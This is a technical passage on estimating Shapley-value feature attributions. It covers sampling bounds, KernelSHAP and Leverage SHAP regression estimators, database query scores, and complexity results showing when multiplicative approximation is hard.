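An additive error of 0.01 can be as large as the scores being estimated. If 100 features have positive scores that add up to 1, the average score is 0.01. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) converts the bound to a percentage error by replacing ε with ε times the score. An error of 10% is an additive error of 0.005 for a score of 0.05, but only 0.0001 for a score of 0.001, so the smaller score requires 2,500 times as many sampled orders. The user also has to know roughly how large the score is before choosing the sample size.

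### Approximating scores that are hard to compute exactly

The proof requires only that the model's output is bounded and that we can evaluate v(S), or even just draw a random number whose expected value is v(S). The weaker requirement matters for the interventional value function, where v(S) is an average that may itself be #P-hard to compute. Instead of computing that average, we can draw one random input z along with each order and switch z's features, one at a time in that order, to their values in the instance. The change in output when feature i is switched lies between −1 and 1 and has expected value φ(i), so the same bound holds. Each order takes only 21 runs of the model.

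Sampling gives an efficient additive approximation for logistic regression, voting forests and neural networks, under any distribution from which inputs can be drawn quickly. This doesn't contradict the hardness proofs, because they require far more accuracy. For logistic regression, the proof requires each score to slightly more than n + 3 binary digits, and at that accuracy the sampling bound requires more than 4^n orders.

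The same method works for some of the dependent distributions under which conditional scores are #P-hard. Under a naive Bayes distribution, one can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the common cause x0 given the coalition's features, draw x0, and then draw each remaining feature given x0. The model's expected output on the resulting input is v(S). Each coalition needs its own input, because fixing a feature's value changes the distribution of the others. For the empirical distribution, one pass over the data gives v(S) exactly.

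In the naive Bayes hardness proof, the score of x0 exceeds 1/2 only if a set of whole numbers can be split into two parts with equal sums. With 40 numbers, one such split into two groups of 20 raises the score by about 2 · 10^−13. Sampling can easily estimate the score to within 0.01, but that is too coarse to determine whether such a split exists.

#### Database queries

For some problems, an additive guarantee can be turned into a multiplicative one. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (2019) proves this for every fixed query that joins tables, including those whose exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute. This works because a nonzero Shapley value for these queries can't be very small.

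The earlier query asks whether any listed student takes any listed course, with enrolments fixed and the 100 student and course rows as players. A student's row can change the answer only if the student takes some listed course. With probability 1/(100 · 99), that course arrives first and the student second, and the student's row then changes the answer from no to yes. Every nonzero score is therefore at least 1/9,900, so an additive error of ε/9,900 guarantees a multiplicative error of ε. A row with score 0 never changes the answer, so its estimate is exactly 0.

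*The Shapley Value in Database Management* calls this the gap property and notes that ORs of join queries have it too. The resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time but is far from practical, since for 100 rows, a multiplicative error of 10% and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 41 billion sampled orders. Many classifiers have no such gap, and for them even an efficient multiplicative approximation is impossible under standard assumptions.

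### When the distribution is an estimate

So far we have assumed that the distribution is known. If we have to estimate it, the bound limits the distance between the estimate and the estimator's expected value, which can differ from the true score if the fitted distribution is wrong. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a bound of this kind for a related measure of how much each input influences a model.

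In the earlier example, the model returns x1, and x1 and x2 are fair coin tosses that agree with probability 0.75. The conditional score of x2 on the instance (1,1) is 0.125. If the fitted distribution instead has the two features agree with probability 0.85, the estimate converges to 0.175 as more orders are drawn, so more sampling does not remove the error.

If every estimated coalition value is within η of the true one, each marginal contribution is off by at most 2η, and so is each score. The total error is then at most ε + 2η. More sampling reduces ε, but reducing η takes more data or a better model of the distribution.

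The range of the marginal contributions may also be unknown, as in the 2026 paper, which estimates it from the sample. A sample can miss the extremes, and Hoeffding's inequality assumes a range that covers every possible value, so the stated probability is then only approximate.

### Estimating all scores by regression

Sampling orders makes only partial use of each evaluation. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) points out that each value v(S) contributes to the estimates of at most two features, the last one added to S and the next one to be added. KernelSHAP treats the estimation as a regression problem, which lets it use each value for all the features at once.

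It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are the coefficients of the best linear approximation to the game. Among all numbers φ(1), …, φ(n) that add up to v(all) − v(empty), they minimise the misfit

Σ k(S) · (v(S) − v(empty) − Σ φ(j))², with k(S) = 1 / (binom(n, s) · s · (n − s))

where the outer sum runs over all coalitions S except the empty and the full one, s is the size of S, and the inner sum runs over the features j in S.

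For three features, all six weights are 1/6. In the loan example, the scores are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. The first two add up to 13/24, which is the predicted difference in value between {x1, x2} and the empty coalition. The true difference is 15/24. Over all six coalitions the misfit is 5/1152, and no other three numbers that add up to 5/8 give a smaller misfit.

KernelSHAP samples coalitions and solves the regression on that sample only. It picks each coalition S with probability proportional to k(S), a heuristic choice that favours very small and very large coalitions.

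#### Leverage SHAP

Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace the heuristic with a standard tool from regression. The leverage score of a data point measures how strongly it can influence the fit, and sampling points in proportion to their leverage scores gives a nearly optimal fit from few points. The regression here has 2^n − 2 points, one per coalition, so calculating the scores one at a time is out of the question. But Musco and Witter prove that the leverage score of S is simply

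k(S) · s · (n − s) = 1 / binom(n, s)

The scores of all coalitions of the same size therefore add up to 1, so one can sample a coalition by picking a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random, then picking a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, coalitions of sizes 1 and 19 make up 11% of the sample, compared with 30% in KernelSHAP.

Their method, Leverage SHAP, needs an expected

O(n · log(n/δ) + n/(εδ))

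evaluations of v. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated scores then have a misfit, measured over all coalitions, of at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible. The ε in this theorem is not an error in the scores themselves. Musco and Witter translate it into one by showing that the sum of the squared errors in the scores is exactly n times the excess misfit. This gives

sum of squared errors ≤ ε · γ · (sum of squared scores)

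Here γ is the smallest possible misfit divided by the part of the game that the linear function explains, beyond giving every feature equal credit. If the game is linear, γ is 0. For the loan rule, γ is 5/36, so with ε = 0.1 the sum of the squared errors is at most 1.4% of the sum of the squared scores. For the 20-feature game with one winning coalition, γ is 184,755. A useful guarantee would require an ε so small that evaluating every coalition would take less computation than sampling.

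Calculating γ exactly requires all the coalition values, so users can't do it for large problems. Musco and Witter calculated it on four datasets with 4 to 12 features. The median γ ranged from 0.14 to 0.40, and on each dataset at least three quarters of the instances had a γ below 1. They also constructed games with increasingly large γ, and the error of every regression method they tried grew with it, so γ affects the actual error as well as the proven guarantee.

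Because of the term n/(εδ), high confidence requires many samples. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies this term by 50, whereas in the bound for sampled orders, with 20 features, the same change increases the number of orders by less than 60%. The O-notation also omits a constant factor, so the theorem doesn't give a sample size that can be used directly.

#### Measured errors

Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets, using tree models so that they could compute the exact scores. They measured the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared scores. The table gives the average ratio for the Communities dataset, with ten evaluations per feature.

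| Sampling probabilities | Single coalitions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.118 | 0.026 |
| leverage scores | 0.067 | 0.014 |

"Pairs" means that whenever the method samples a coalition, it also evaluates its complement. On this dataset, pairing reduces the error by a factor of nearly five, while changing the probabilities reduces it by a factor of less than two.

Leverage SHAP had, on average, half the squared error of the KernelSHAP version in the shap package, which already samples coalitions in pairs and avoids repeats. That average includes small datasets on which the sample covered a large share of all coalitions, where the advantage was sometimes much larger. On the four datasets with more than 16 features, squared error fell by about 35%, so the typical error in a score fell by only about 20%. Leverage SHAP also did best when the experimenters added low or moderate noise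 to the coalition values, which is relevant when one estimates v(S) from a few random inputs.

The released program fixes the number of coalitions of each size instead of choosing it at random, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to the program Musco and Witter tested. But they believe the guarantee still holds.

### Guarantees for KernelSHAP

*A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) gives the first finite-sample guarantee for KernelSHAP, which had been in use for eight years. The analysis covers any sampling probabilities. One term in the bound is proportional to the largest ratio between a coalition's leverage score and its probability of being sampled. With n features, this ratio is n − 1 for every coalition in Leverage SHAP. In KernelSHAP it is largest for medium-sized coalitions, which the method samples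 too rarely. KernelSHAP's largest ratio exceeds Leverage SHAP's by a factor that grows roughly as log n. It is about 35 instead of 19 for 20 features, and about 259 instead of 99 for 100 features.

The other term depends on which coalitions the linear function fits badly. KernelSHAP does relatively well when those coalitions are very small or very large, and Leverage SHAP does relatively well when they are medium-sized. Chen and colleagues also propose a compromise that picks coalition size s with probability proportional to 1/√(s(n − s)). In their experiments on tree models, the compromise did slightly worse than leverage scores, and KernelSHAP's probabilities did worse than both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that users can't calculate the bounds, because these depend on unknown properties of the game.

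#### A bound with explicit numbers

*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) gives a bound that one can calculate. It applies to a simpler estimator, which uses the compromise probabilities but takes a weighted average instead of solving a regression. Each positive sampled value v(S) raises the estimates of the features in S and lowers those of the others, and each negative value does the reverse.

The bound limits the total error, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If the output lies between 0 and 1, subtracting 1/2 from it changes no score and leaves values of at most 1/2 in size. The total error is then below ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

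(nD/ε²) · ln(2/δ), with D = (Σ 1/√(s(n − s)))²

evaluations, where s runs from 1 to n − 1. For 20 features D is about 6.2, and it never exceeds π². To guarantee the same total error by sampling orders, one would need a number of evaluations that grows like n² · log(n/δ). Li and colleagues save a factor of n by using each value for all the features. They save the logarithm of n by bounding the errors of all the features together instead of adding up n separate failure probabilities.

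Whether this is an improvement for 20 features depends on what one wants to guarantee. If all 20 scores are off by 0.01, the total error is 0.045. Guaranteeing that total takes about 228,000 evaluations, compared with 2.8 million for sampled orders, but a single score could then be off by as much as 0.045. Guaranteeing that every score is within 0.01 would require a total error of at most 0.01, which takes 4.6 million evaluations. Sampling orders takes fewer evaluations for that guarantee, and evaluating all the coalitions takes fewer than either.

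Li and colleagues also show that, for their estimator, pairing always reduces the average squared error if the coalition values never change sign, but can increase it if they do.

The adaptive method Adalina subtracts the average of the sampled values from each value, which provably reduces the average squared error. It performed consistently well on twelve datasets with up to 3,072 features, but mainly for alternatives to the Shapley value such as the Banzhaf value. For the Shapley value itself, a version of KernelSHAP that subtracts a multiple of the coalition's size was sometimes much more accurate. This may remove more of the variation because a model's output often rises or falls steadily as features are added.

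## When is even approximation hard?

Sampling can estimate a Shapley value to within 0.01 for almost any model with bounded outputs, but it is of little use for a value like 0.0000005. A multiplicative guarantee would be useful even for values this small, because it limits the error to a fraction of the value itself. For some very simple models, however, no polynomial-time algorithm can provide such a guarantee under standard assumptions, even if the allowed error is 99% of the value.

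### Zero and almost zero

The usual goal is a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS. Given an input and an error ε, an FPRAS returns an answer within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true one with probability at least 3/4. Its running time must be polynomial in the input size and in 1/ε. The success probability can be raised as close to 1 as we like by running the algorithm several times and taking the median.

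For any ε below 1, 0 is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true score if and only if the true score is 0, and in that case it is the only acceptable answer. An FPRAS for Shapley values must therefore distinguish scores that are exactly 0 from those that are not. An approximation with a small additive error does not need to make this distinction.

For example, suppose a model is the OR of 31 features, each a fair coin toss, and all of them are 1 in the instance. The average output is 1 − 2^−31, so the features split a total score of 2^−31 equally, about 1.5 · 10^−11 each. An FPRAS would have to distinguish this score from 0.

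### DNF formulas are easy to count but hard to explain

Counting the satisfying assignments of a DNF formula and computing its Shapley values are both #P-hard. But the count has an FPRAS, which Richard Karp, Michael Luby and Neal Madras published in 1989.

Counting the assignments that satisfy a single term is easy, because the term fixes some variables and leaves the rest free. Adding these counts over all terms includes some assignments more than once. To correct for this, the algorithm draws random pairs of a term and an assignment that satisfies it, and checks whether that term is the first in the formula that the assignment satisfies. Every satisfying assignment has exactly one first term, so the algorithm estimates the count by multiplying the total number of possible pairs by the fraction of sampled pairs that pass.

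The loan rule, written as (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3), has two satisfying assignments for each term, which makes four pairs of a term and an assignment. Three pairs pass, because (1,1,1) satisfies both terms but counts only with the first. The rule therefore has 4 · 3/4 = 3 satisfying assignments. With t terms, at least 1/t of the pairs pass, so a sample of polynomial size estimates this fraction with a small relative error.

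Arenas and colleagues proved that Shapley values for DNF formulas have no FPRAS unless NP = RP. That equality would give every problem in NP a fast randomized algorithm that never wrongly answers "yes", and complexity theorists widely believe it is false.

The proof takes any DNF formula φ, adds a new variable x and forms φ OR x, which is still a DNF formula. All features are fair coin tosses, and x is 1 in the instance. Once x is known, the output is certain to be 1. Before that, x is 0 half the time, and then the output is 1 only if φ is true. The marginal contribution of x to a coalition S is therefore

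1/2 · P(φ is false | S)

This contribution is never negative, and for the empty coalition it is positive unless φ is true on every input. The score of x is therefore 0 exactly when φ is always true. Deciding whether a DNF formula is always true is coNP-complete, because the formula is always true exactly when its negation, a CNF formula, is unsatisfiable. An algorithm that approximates the score within any fixed multiplicative error below 100% would decide whether φ is always true.

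#### Why the counting algorithm does not help

A marginal contribution is the difference between two averages. For a DNF formula, the counting algorithm can estimate each average with a small relative error, but the relative error in their difference may still be large. If the true averages are 1 and 0.999 and each estimate is within 1%, the estimated difference can be anything from −0.019 to 0.021, while the true difference is 0.001.

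Estimating this difference to within 10% requires estimating each average to within about 0.00005, which is still feasible. In the OR of 31 features, the averages for the empty coalition are 1 and 1 − 2^−31, so the same relative accuracy requires estimating each average to within about 2 · 10^−11. Each additional feature halves the permitted error, so the running time grows exponentially.

The equivalence between computing exact Shapley scores and computing exact averages does not extend to approximation. The reductions of Van den Broeck and colleagues subtract averages and solve linear equations, which can turn small relative errors into large ones.

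### Two variables per term

The φ OR x argument doesn't work for monotone DNF formulas, which have no negated variables. Such a formula is false when every variable is 0, so the score of x is always positive and there is no zero to detect. Arenas and colleagues proved that approximating the score is still hard, even if each term has at most two variables. Their proof uses cliques, which are sets of nodes in a graph with an edge between every two of them. The empty set and single nodes count as cliques.

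For a graph G, let θ(G) be the OR of the terms "a AND b" for all pairs of nodes a and b without an edge between them. An input selects the nodes whose variables are 1, and θ(G) is false exactly when these nodes form a clique. The loan rule is θ(G) for the graph with nodes x1, x2 and x3 and a single edge between x2 and x3. Its five cliques (the empty set, the three single nodes, and the pair x2 and x3) correspond to the five inputs the rule rejects.

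We now add x as before and explain the instance in which every feature is 1. The marginal contribution of x to S is half the probability that a random input whose features in S are all 1 selects a clique. The score of x, which we call s(G), is therefore a weighted count of the cliques in G. For the loan rule's graph, s(G) is 29/192.

Arenas and colleagues make large cliques dominate this count by replacing each node with r copies, which are connected to one another and to all copies of the node's neighbours. (In the formula, this replaces each variable with an OR of r new ones, the same substitution that Kara and colleagues use.) A clique with ℓ nodes produces (2^r − 1)^ℓ cliques in the new graph, because we can choose any nonempty set of copies for each node.

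The proof also needs a consequence of the PCP theorem, a central result about the limits of approximation. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of m nodes from graphs whose cliques all have at most m/3 nodes. For a graph with n nodes and r = n², the score of x after copying satisfies

score · 2^(nr+1) ≥ 2^(mr) / (nr + 1) if there is a clique of m nodes

score · 2^(nr+1) ≤ 2^(2mr/3 + n) if all cliques have at most m/3 nodes

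With n = 10 and m = 6, the lower bound for the first case is more than 10^54 times the upper bound for the second. An estimate with any fixed multiplicative error below 100% would distinguish the two cases once n is large enough. The result also holds for monotone 2CNF formulas by negation, as with exact scores.

The scores in this proof are extremely small. In the example with n = 10, the score of x is below 10^−30 in both cases, as long as at least two nodes in the original graph have no edge between them. If sampling reports such a score as 0, it does no harm to someone who wants to know which features influenced a prediction. The theorem matters more to someone who needs to know whether a feature has any influence at all.

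### Which of two features scores higher?

Many users care more about the ranking of the features than the scores. Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, can decide which of two features has the higher score. This holds even for monotone DNF formulas with at most three variables per term.

The proof shows that an algorithm for comparing scores could also approximate s(G). Given two graphs G and H on the same nodes, it uses the formula

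(θ(H) AND x) OR (θ(G) AND y)

and the instance in which x and y are 0 and all the nodes are 1. Learning that x = 0 removes the part with θ(H), and learning that y = 0 removes the part with θ(G). Working through the Shapley formula shows that the score of y minus the score of x is s(G) − s(H). If G is the loan rule's graph and H has three nodes and no edges, the difference is 29/192 − 18/192 = 11/192, so y ranks above x.

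Arenas and colleagues then compare G with a series of graphs whose scores they can calculate. The graph H_t has t isolated nodes, and its other n − t nodes form a clique. Its score is

s(H_t) = 1/((t + 1) · 2^(t+1)) + t(n + 2) / (n(n + 1) · 2^(n+1))

The formula in the paper omits part of the second term because it doesn't count isolated nodes as cliques for the empty coalition, but the proof still works with the correct formula. For ten nodes, the scores for t = 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 0.0418, 0.0158, 0.0065 and 0.0029. From t = 2 onwards, each score is less than three times the next, so finding where s(G) falls in the series would determine it to within a factor of three, which the clique argument rules out.

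#### What this means for lists of top features

No efficient algorithm can correctly rank the features of every such formula. Even naming the top feature is hard for closely related formulas. If we negate the formula above, every score changes sign, and only x and y can then have positive scores. The top feature is whichever of the two has the higher score, so naming it means comparing them.

However, the hard cases are near ties. After the copying step, θ(G) is true on almost every input, and so is θ(H) in the comparisons that matter. The formula therefore behaves almost exactly like x OR y. Both features score about −3/8, and their scores differ by far too little to matter to a user.

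Sampling can still rank features whose scores are well separated. If every estimate is within ε of the true score, two features are in the right order whenever their estimates differ by more than 2ε. This is certain to happen if their true scores differ by more than 4ε. With ε = 0.01, a score of 0.30 reliably ranks above 0.20, but the order of 0.20 and 0.195 remains uncertain. Guaranteeing a clear separation between those two would require ε below 0.00125, and so more than 64 times as many sampled feature orders. In a list of top features, close scores are therefore better shown as tied than ordered by differences smaller than the error.

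### Models in general

For arbitrary models, Musco and Witter give a shorter argument that doesn't need a distribution. They compare a game in which every coalition has value 0 with one in which a single coalition has a non-zero value. All scores are 0 in the first game, but the members of that coalition have non-zero scores in the second. A multiplicative approximation must distinguish the two games, even if it allows errors of a large constant factor.

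If an algorithm can only evaluate coalitions, it has to search for the special one. With 20 features and a special coalition chosen at random, the algorithm must evaluate about 786,000 of the 1,048,576 coalitions to find it with probability 3/4. This bound requires no unproven assumption. If the algorithm can also inspect the model's circuit, the search becomes the problem of deciding whether a circuit has a satisfying input, which is NP-complete.

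Musco and Witter conclude that a multiplicative error guarantee is unreasonable to ask for, and their guarantee for Leverage SHAP bounds the regression error instead. Their conclusion is right for arbitrary models but too pessimistic for some restricted classes. For example, their argument doesn't apply to DNF formulas, because finding a satisfying assignment for one is trivial.

### When non-zero scores cannot be tiny

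When the features are fair coin tosses, each feature in an OR of 31 features has a tiny score, because the output is almost certain to be 1 before we know any of them. Under the baseline value function with an all-zero reference input, the output starts at 0 and the first feature added changes it to 1, so each feature scores 1/31.

Database queries use this kind of value function, with absent rows in place of zeros. Suppose a query needs at most k rows to produce a "yes", and there are n rows whose contributions we want to score. If a row ever changes the answer, it belongs to a minimal set of at most k rows that together produce a "yes". The row changes the answer whenever the rest of this set arrives first and the row itself comes next. For a set of k rows, this happens with probability at least

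(k − 1)! (n − k)! / n!

and smaller sets only improve the bound (if k is at most n/2). For 100 rows, this gives the earlier bound of 1/9,900 for k = 2, about 1/485,000 for k = 3 and about 1/376 million for k = 5.

The gap property turns additive sampling into an FPRAS if the query can be evaluated in polynomial time. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* defines the property to mean that every non-zero score is at least 1 divided by some polynomial in the size of the database. The guarantee covers only fixed queries, because the bound shrinks exponentially as k grows.

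For formulas with two unnegated variables per term, whether the scores are easy to approximate therefore depends on the value function. The scores have an FPRAS with an all-zero reference input and an all-one instance, but with fair coin tosses they have none unless NP = RP.

An FPRAS can still be too slow to use. Going from k = 2 to k = 3 makes the smallest score 49 times smaller, so the sampling bound grows by a factor of about 2,400. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) acknowledge that practical implementations appear challenging, and they propose scoring a row by the minimal sets that contain it, weighted according to their sizes. These scores are the Shapley values of a different game, and for fixed queries of this kind they can be computed exactly in polynomial time.

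#### Long paths and negation

The lower bound can fail if there is no limit on how many rows a "yes" requires. *The Shapley Value in Database Management* reports a result by Khalil and Kimelfeld about queries that search a graph for a path whose labels match a given pattern. Under standard assumptions, the scores have an FPRAS exactly when only finitely many label sequences match the pattern. One can therefore approximate the scores efficiently if the query asks for a flight route with at most one connection, but not if it allows unlimited connections.

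Negation can also make non-zero scores tiny. Suppose a query asks whether any active employee has a task that is not marked as done. We score the rows that mark tasks as done and the rows that list active employees, except Anna's, which is always present. Anna has ten tasks, each with a row that marks it as done. Ben and ten other employees share one other task, which has no such row. Adding Ben's row changes the answer only if all ten of Anna's tasks are already marked as done and none of the other ten employees' rows has been added. Its score is 10! · 10!/21!, or about 1 in 3.9 million, and it shrinks exponentially as the numbers of tasks and employees grow.

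A tiny score defeats the argument from additive sampling, but it doesn't prove that every other method fails. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) shows that additive sampling still works for queries with negation, since each marginal contribution is −1, 0 or 1. The same work identified a query with negation that has no FPRAS with multiplicative error. Its proof relies on the difficulty of deciding whether a row can ever change the answer. (*The Shapley Value in Database Management* gives the assumption as P ≠ RP, presumably a slip for NP ≠ RP, since most complexity theorists believe that P and RP are equal.)

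#### When additive error is hard too

Additive sampling also fails if we can't evaluate coalitions efficiently. One measure of a database's inconsistency is the smallest number of rows we must delete for the rest to obey certain rules, such as "each employee has only one department". For some sets of rules, this number is NP-hard to compute. The rows' Shapley values add up to this number, so estimating each of the n values to within 1/(3n) would give the total to within 1/3, and rounding to the nearest whole number would recover it exactly. For these rules, the Shapley values therefore have neither an additive nor a multiplicative FPRAS unless NP = RP.
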